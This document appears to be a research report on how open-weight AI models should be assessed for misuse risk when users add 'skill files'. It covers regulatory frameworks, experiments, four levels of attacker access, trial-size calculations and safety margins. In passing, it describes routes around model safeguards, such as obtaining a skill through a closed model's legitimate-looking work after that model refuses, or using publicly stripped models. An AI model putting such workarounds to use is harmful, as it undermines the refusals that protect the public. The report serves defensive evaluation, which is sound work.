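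Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. It rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This independently supports Z.ai's claim of a large jump.

### What laws, guidance and company frameworks ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to open-weight models that pose systemic risk. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, providers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. Someone who modifies a model can become its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A skill file may have a large effect on what a model can do, but writing one does not alter the model, so this rule would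 probably not make the file's author a provider.

Companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". In biology, the test is whether novices get meaningful help, regardless of the tools used, so help from a model with a skill file could count. But the framework leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment", as METR notes.

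American guidance is voluntary and much of it is still in draft. CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sets out preliminary practices for testing language models and agents. CAISI acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. NIST, the US standards agency and CAISI's parent, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on another draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is how much a system improves what people can do, which is closer to misuse than a benchmark score is. The US AI Safety Institute had also released a second public draft of its guidelines on misuse risk before CAISI replaced it in June 2025.

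### What the two 2026 proposals ask for

The framework by Tse and colleagues sets the most demanding standard, requiring an assessment to "track the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". The preceding text defines the relevant capability as what a well-resourced actor can extract "through fine-tuning", and the framework never mentions skill files. Without that definition, the standard would include anything a model can do with the best skill files.

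Its list of interventions to test is similarly narrow. It includes fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and backdoor insertion. All of these change the model or its internal activity, or produce a new model from it. A developer could test every item and still not learn what the unchanged model does with good instructions.

Two other passages come closer. The framework divides potential users into four groups:

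- Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can also do "agent engineering" and "system-level optimization".
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Writing and testing skills could reasonably count as agent engineering. Tse and colleagues also warn that ordinary users can benefit from the work of more capable groups. Their example is a professional team that removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model. A team could publish a skill collection in the same way.

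The other passage is the advice to retest a model after material changes. The list of changes includes "tool-use and agent capabilities", which might cover a much better skill collection. But the passage is in the guidance on analysis before deployment, and the other items on the list are changes that the developer makes. It does not clearly oblige anyone to retest a released model when other people publish better skill files for it.

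*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research agenda, also focuses on changes to the model. It calls for tests under "fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, or other interventions" and points out that no standard procedure exists for these tests. According to the paper, relatively simple methods, including longer reasoning, can raise a model well above its advertised capabilities, and these "capability overhangs" are poorly understood for open-weight models. Skill files could be one source of an overhang, but the paper does not discuss them.

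The paper does discuss harmful information that a model receives while running. It cites an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper in its context. The authors ask researchers to compare models with and without knowledge of a subject on complex real-world tasks when both can search for information. They believe nobody has run this test on large models. But this passage is in the chapter on building safeguards into models. In the chapter on evaluation, the authors do not ask developers to test a model with dangerous documents or expert procedures in its context before releasing it.

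## Whether assessments should assume the best available skills

An assessor can test an open-weight model with no skill files, with public files as users find them, or with the best files a capable attacker could get. Testing without skill files can greatly understate what the model can do. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 28.0% on spreadsheet tasks with no skill and 73.1% with a skill derived from watching the closed model GPT-5.6 Terra work.

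The most defensible approach is to assume good skill files when measuring what a model can do, and to estimate separately how likely attackers are to have them. OpenAI, CAISI, UK AISI and Tse and colleagues take no position on this in their published assessments and framework, so most of the arguments below are inferences from their methods and from experiments, not positions that a named person has defended.

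### The case for assuming good skills

The simplest argument for assuming the best available skills is their low cost. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, who could easily afford a skill file too.

Using a skill file takes no training equipment. Files that people write after the assessment work with the weights they already have, so a score from release day goes out of date.

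Existing principles of risk assessment also support assuming the best available skills. Jackson and colleagues assess the whole AI system, not just the model. Tse and colleagues call for worst-case tests because other people can get more out of a model than its released version shows, and the same reasoning applies to skill files.

### Objections and replies

A capable attacker may fail to find the right file or to adapt it. Liu and colleagues found that two open-weight models did no better with a public skill collection than with no skills when the collection lacked files made for the tasks. But once one person adapts a file successfully, everyone else can copy it.

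Adapted files can also help with tasks other than those used to adapt them. Lan and colleagues tested the spreadsheet skill they had repaired for GPT-4.1-mini on 250 questions about tables. Accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 44.4% with the original skill. The version repaired for GPT-5.4-mini raised that model's accuracy only from 75.6% to 77.6%.

This reply is strongest for common software work, where people share files freely, and weaker for a secret project whose members cannot ask for help or test their instructions safely. The difficulty of getting a good file is a reason to lower the estimated likelihood of misuse, but it does not change what the model can do with one.

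Another objection is that nobody can identify the best skill collection, because registries change daily and no one can search every possible set of instructions. An assessor can still use a collection from a stated date and treat the result as a lower bound. Fine-tuning has the same limitation. OpenAI's study lists small training sets among the reasons it may have underestimated gpt-oss, and its results were still useful.

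Users of rival models can install the same skill files, but the gains vary too much for an assessor to assume that they cancel out and leave the marginal risk unchanged. The gains ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across the 18 configurations that Li and colleagues tested, and from 5.5 to 22 points across the models that Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested. The second range partly reflects the scoring, which rewarded models for following the skill's own instructions. Even if the gains did cancel out, skills would still raise the absolute risk.

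The most serious objection is that a series of worst-case assumptions can make every release look dangerous. Suppose an attacker needs rare expertise, an excellent skill file and a way to avoid detection. If one attacker in ten meets each condition, independently of the others, only one in a thousand meets all three, so an assessor who assumes all three is describing a very unusual attacker. Excessive caution can also harm defenders, who use open-weight models too. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt these models and run them on their own systems to find weaknesses and respond to incidents.

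Assessors should keep capability and likelihood separate and count each concern once. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one, partly because more people can modify it. They apply that lower threshold to the model as released. If an assessor has already raised the score by adding skills, lowering the threshold for the same reason would count their effect twice.

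### Four levels of access

"Best available" means different things for different attackers. The table separates four assumptions that an assessor could make.

| Assumption | Who could reach this level | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | Anyone who can run the model or pay for hosting | Running the model |
| Public skills as found | Ordinary users | Time spent searching |
| Public skills adapted to the tested model | Skilled developers and professional teams | A few dozen tasks with known answers, a stronger model to diagnose failures, and repeated runs |
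| Skills newly written by the strongest usable model | Skilled developers and professional teams, if a stronger model will do the work | About $21 per task with OpenSkill, or two models' runs on 57 to 100 practice tasks with D-Skill |

Current assessments usually test models without skills, which makes results easy to compare. If this is the only test, the results apply only to users who never install skills.

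Assessors can reasonably assume that ordinary users will use public skill files without changing them, but those files often help so little that skills look unimportant. An assessor who tested only unmodified files would miss the larger gains that a determined user could get by revising them.

Lan and colleagues used 20 training tasks and 30 validation tasks per benchmark to adapt public files. A less demanding method from Liu and colleagues doesn't need the target task. A model invents requests that the skill might serve, compares its work with and without the file, and uses the comparison to revise the file. On SkillsBench without the curated files, this raised the score of the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B from 19.7% to 24.6% but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 38.4% to 37.4%. Ordinary users can also reach this level if someone publishes an adapted file.

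The strongest model an attacker could use to write a new skill depends on the subject. Any closed model will help with spreadsheets, but for weapons, an attacker would have to get around a closed model's safeguards or rely on an open-weight model.

D-Skill shows that the stronger model does not have to write the skill file itself. The weaker model (the student) and the stronger one (the teacher) each attempt the same practice tasks once. For each task, an analyst model compares the two records and draws up to three lessons, each about something the teacher did differently or something both did that is worth keeping. The analyst sees the teacher's actions but not the teacher's reasoning. Another step merges the lessons into one skill for the student. The method needs no correct answers, so it doesn't require a program to score the attempts.

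Yuan and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, to do the analysis and writing for the spreadsheet skill, while GPT-5.6 Terra only carried out the tasks. A closed model that refused to write a skill file could therefore still contribute to one by doing related work that looked legitimate. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the teacher, Qwen reached 71.7%, almost the same as with Terra. Each teacher already had its own skill, so the result does not show what either could have taught without one.

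The strongest model does not always write the best skill files. In *SkillOS* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to manage a skill collection did better at that task than a much stronger Gemini model. An assessor should therefore try skill files from more than one model.

Most assessments should mainly assume that attackers will use adapted public skills, because adapting them takes modest effort and many people can use one person's work. Newly written skills deserve a separate test where a single success could kill many people, because most of the risk may then come from a few attackers who would make the extra effort to write them.

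### Whether fine-tuning already covers the gain

A developer that has trained its model for maximum capability might consider a skill test redundant. Several experiments have used ordinary tasks to compare skills with training. Yuan and colleagues found that a D-Skill file beat one pass of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, on the teacher's runs and remained competitive with several passes. *SkillBoost* (2026) reports that repeatedly revised skills performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning and two forms of reinforcement learning.

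*Learning by Doing* (2026) compares its method, Zep Agent Skills, with published results for RSD, a fine-tuning method. The table shows results for both methods with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld's household chores.

| Method | Changes the weights | Starting score (%) | Final score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD, several rounds of training | Yes | 62.9 | 76.6 | 13.7 |
| Zep Agent Skills, weak starting setup | No | 42.8 | 75.4 | 32.6 |
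| Zep Agent Skills, strong starting setup | No | 74.6 | 82.8 | 8.2 |

The same model's starting scores differ by up to 31.8 points, more than twice what RSD's training added. The gain of 8.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 13.9, which just includes RSD's gain. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better, but it shows that changing only the context can produce gains as large as those from training.

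For an assessment, it matters whether skills still help after the training. The closest test is *Skill2Env* (2026). The AllSpark team generated practice tasks from public skills and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,500 high-scoring runs by another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The training raised Qwen's SkillsBench score by 14.3 points with skills on and by 10.4 with them off, so skills added 3.9 points more after the training than before it. If the training had taught the model what the files contained, the skills should have added less.

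This is limited evidence. The model could still reach the skill files when skills were off, so the two conditions were not fully separate. The training tasks also came from skills and may have taught the model to use skill files better. Training for some other purpose might not have the same effect.

No published experiment appears to train an open-weight model for maximum dangerous capability and then test it with and without good skill files. Until someone runs that experiment, assessors should not treat fine-tuning as a substitute for testing with skill files. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and strengthen weak abilities, while a skill file can supply a new procedure or details of software released after the training. A thorough assessor would fine-tune the model first and then adapt the files to the fine-tuned version.

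Skills also make it easier to treat rival models equally. OpenAI reports in its study that it did not have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. Adapting a skill file to each model would take far fewer resources.

### How test conditions change a score

Adding a skill lengthens the prompt and may change the number of steps or the form of the answer. These changes can alter a score even if the model's underlying behaviour stays the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured their effect on six models, using 60,112 scored answers. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

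The models answered questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct agent. In the second, one agent answered, another reviewed the answer, and the first revised it. The third, called map-reduce, split a question into parts, answered each with a separate call to the model, and combined the results.

The ReAct and review scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Some individual models' scores changed much more. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

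Some of the loss came from the test's design. Most questions were multiple choice, but under map-reduce the calls that answered the parts rarely saw the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, Opus recovered 91% of what it had lost, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

The form of the question and the scoring method also affected the results. On four of five benchmarks, multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions gave average scores about 5 to 20 points apart. Five other findings relied on an AI judge's reading of the answers. Using a keyword search for refusals instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of them.

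Gringras did not test skill files or dangerous capabilities, so these figures do not show how a skill would affect a hacking score. But a 10-point difference can evidently come from the test itself. A skill that tells a model to present its answer differently could lower the score without making the model less capable. Gringras concludes that safety must be tested in each configuration. For a skill test, this means keeping the harness and scoring fixed and reading a sample of the failed runs.

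### A test an assessor could run

The following procedure covers all four levels of access:

1. Save a copy of a public skill collection on a stated date and record how the models will search it. Set the tasks, scoring rules and danger threshold before running anything. Gringras registered the main hypotheses publicly in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis later.
2. Choose the comparison models. Include several existing open-weight models, since skills can change their ranking. Include a leading closed model with its safeguards on and, if the developer permits it, with them off.
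3. Run every model without skills and with the public skills as found. Use the same harness and token budget throughout. A further run with irrelevant text of similar length would show whether the instructions themselves caused any gain.
4. Adapt the files to each model with equal effort, meaning the same authoring model, practice tasks, number of revisions and token budget. Keep the practice tasks out of the final test.
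5. For the most severe harms, have the strongest usable models write new files, and repeat the test on a version of the new model fine-tuned for maximum capability. Keep any dangerous files private. OpenAI's study gives only high-level details of the training, and OpenAI did not release the resulting weights.
6. Report every model's score, the like-for-like gap and the mixed comparison, all with confidence intervals.

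The adaptation should produce at least three separate files per model, because scores vary between files as well as between runs. Yuan and colleagues made three skills independently from GPT-5.6 Terra's spreadsheet work and tested each twice with Qwen. The standard deviation of the six scores was 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 for two runs with no skill. An assessor who wrote only one file could mistake chance variation for a real advantage.

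### How many trials the test needs

Suppose the assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two pass rates at the 5% significance level. If every trial uses a different task, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. To distinguish 40% from 50%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

Fewer trials are enough when scores are near 0% or 100%, because results vary less there. Gringras calculated that 500 questions per group would detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points from 90%.

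Finding out whether skills change the gap between two models takes more trials, because the calculation involves four pass rates, each with its own error. The square bracket then contains four terms. Take these invented results:

| Model | No skills (%) | Adapted skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New open-weight model | 40 | 58 |
| Best existing open-weight model | 38 | 46 |
| Leading closed model | 55 | 67 |

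The new model's lead over the existing open-weight model grows from 2 points to 12. To detect this change of 10 points, the assessor needs about 760 trials for each model in each condition. With that many, the results would be:

| Comparison | Estimate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over existing open-weight model, no skills | 2 | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| Lead over existing open-weight model, both with skills | 12 | 7.0 to 17.0 |
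| Change in that lead | 10 | 3.0 to 17.0 |
| Like-for-like gap to closed model, no skills | 15 | 10.0 to 20.0 |
| Like-for-like gap to closed model, both with skills | 9 | 4.2 to 13.8 |
| Mixed comparison, new model with skills against closed model without | 3 | −2.0 to 8.0 |

The assessor could not tell the two open-weight models apart without skills, but with skills the new one is clearly ahead. The mixed comparison is less conclusive because its interval includes zero. The gap to the closed model appears to shrink by 6 points, but this is also within the margin of error.

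Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than new tasks. If a task gets m attempts and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n trials are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts at each of 76 tasks are worth only about 138 independent trials, not 760. Giving every model the same tasks makes up for some of this loss, since a hard task tends to lower all the scores together.

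Current benchmarks are often too small for this purpose. SkillsBench, for example, has only seven cybersecurity tasks. An assessor with so few tasks should report that the test could miss a 10-point change and not treat the lack of a clear difference as evidence of safety. Detecting a 20-point change requires about 190 trials per model and condition, a quarter as many as for a 10-point change.

The cost of a test depends mainly on the length of the tasks. Testing three models in two conditions would take 4,560 trials. UK AISI's July estimate for GLM-5.2 was about $46 per 100 million tokens. At that price, the trials would cost about $210,000 in total if each used 100 million tokens, and about $5,200 if each used 2.5 million. Using a more expensive closed model or adapting the files would add to the cost. Most developers that can train a leading open-weight model could still afford a precise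 test on short tasks.

### Leaving a margin and testing again

The score on release day needs a margin for skill files that people will write later. Suppose the danger threshold in the example is 65%, and the assessor expects better files to raise scores by one percentage point a month until the next test in six months. The new model scored 58%, with an upper confidence limit of 61.5%. Adding 6 points to that limit gives 67.5%, which is over the threshold. The same calculation gives 55.5% for the existing open-weight model, which is under it.

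The assessor should therefore treat the release as one that could pose a danger that existing open-weight models do not. A test without skills would have put the new model at 49.5%, even with the same margin, and raised no concern. The rate of one point a month is invented, but an assessor could estimate a real one by running an older model with skill collections from different dates.

The assessor should also decide in advance what will trigger another test before the six months are over:

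- A new skill collection or writing method raises the model's score on a harmless but related benchmark by more than the margin.
- A stronger model that attackers could use to write or demonstrate skills becomes available.
- Someone publishes a much better harness or a more capable fine-tuned version of the model.
- Investigators find that attackers have used the model with skill files.

Even after the release, defenders can learn from a bad result that they have less time than they expected, and the developer can use it as a more realistic starting point for judging its next model.
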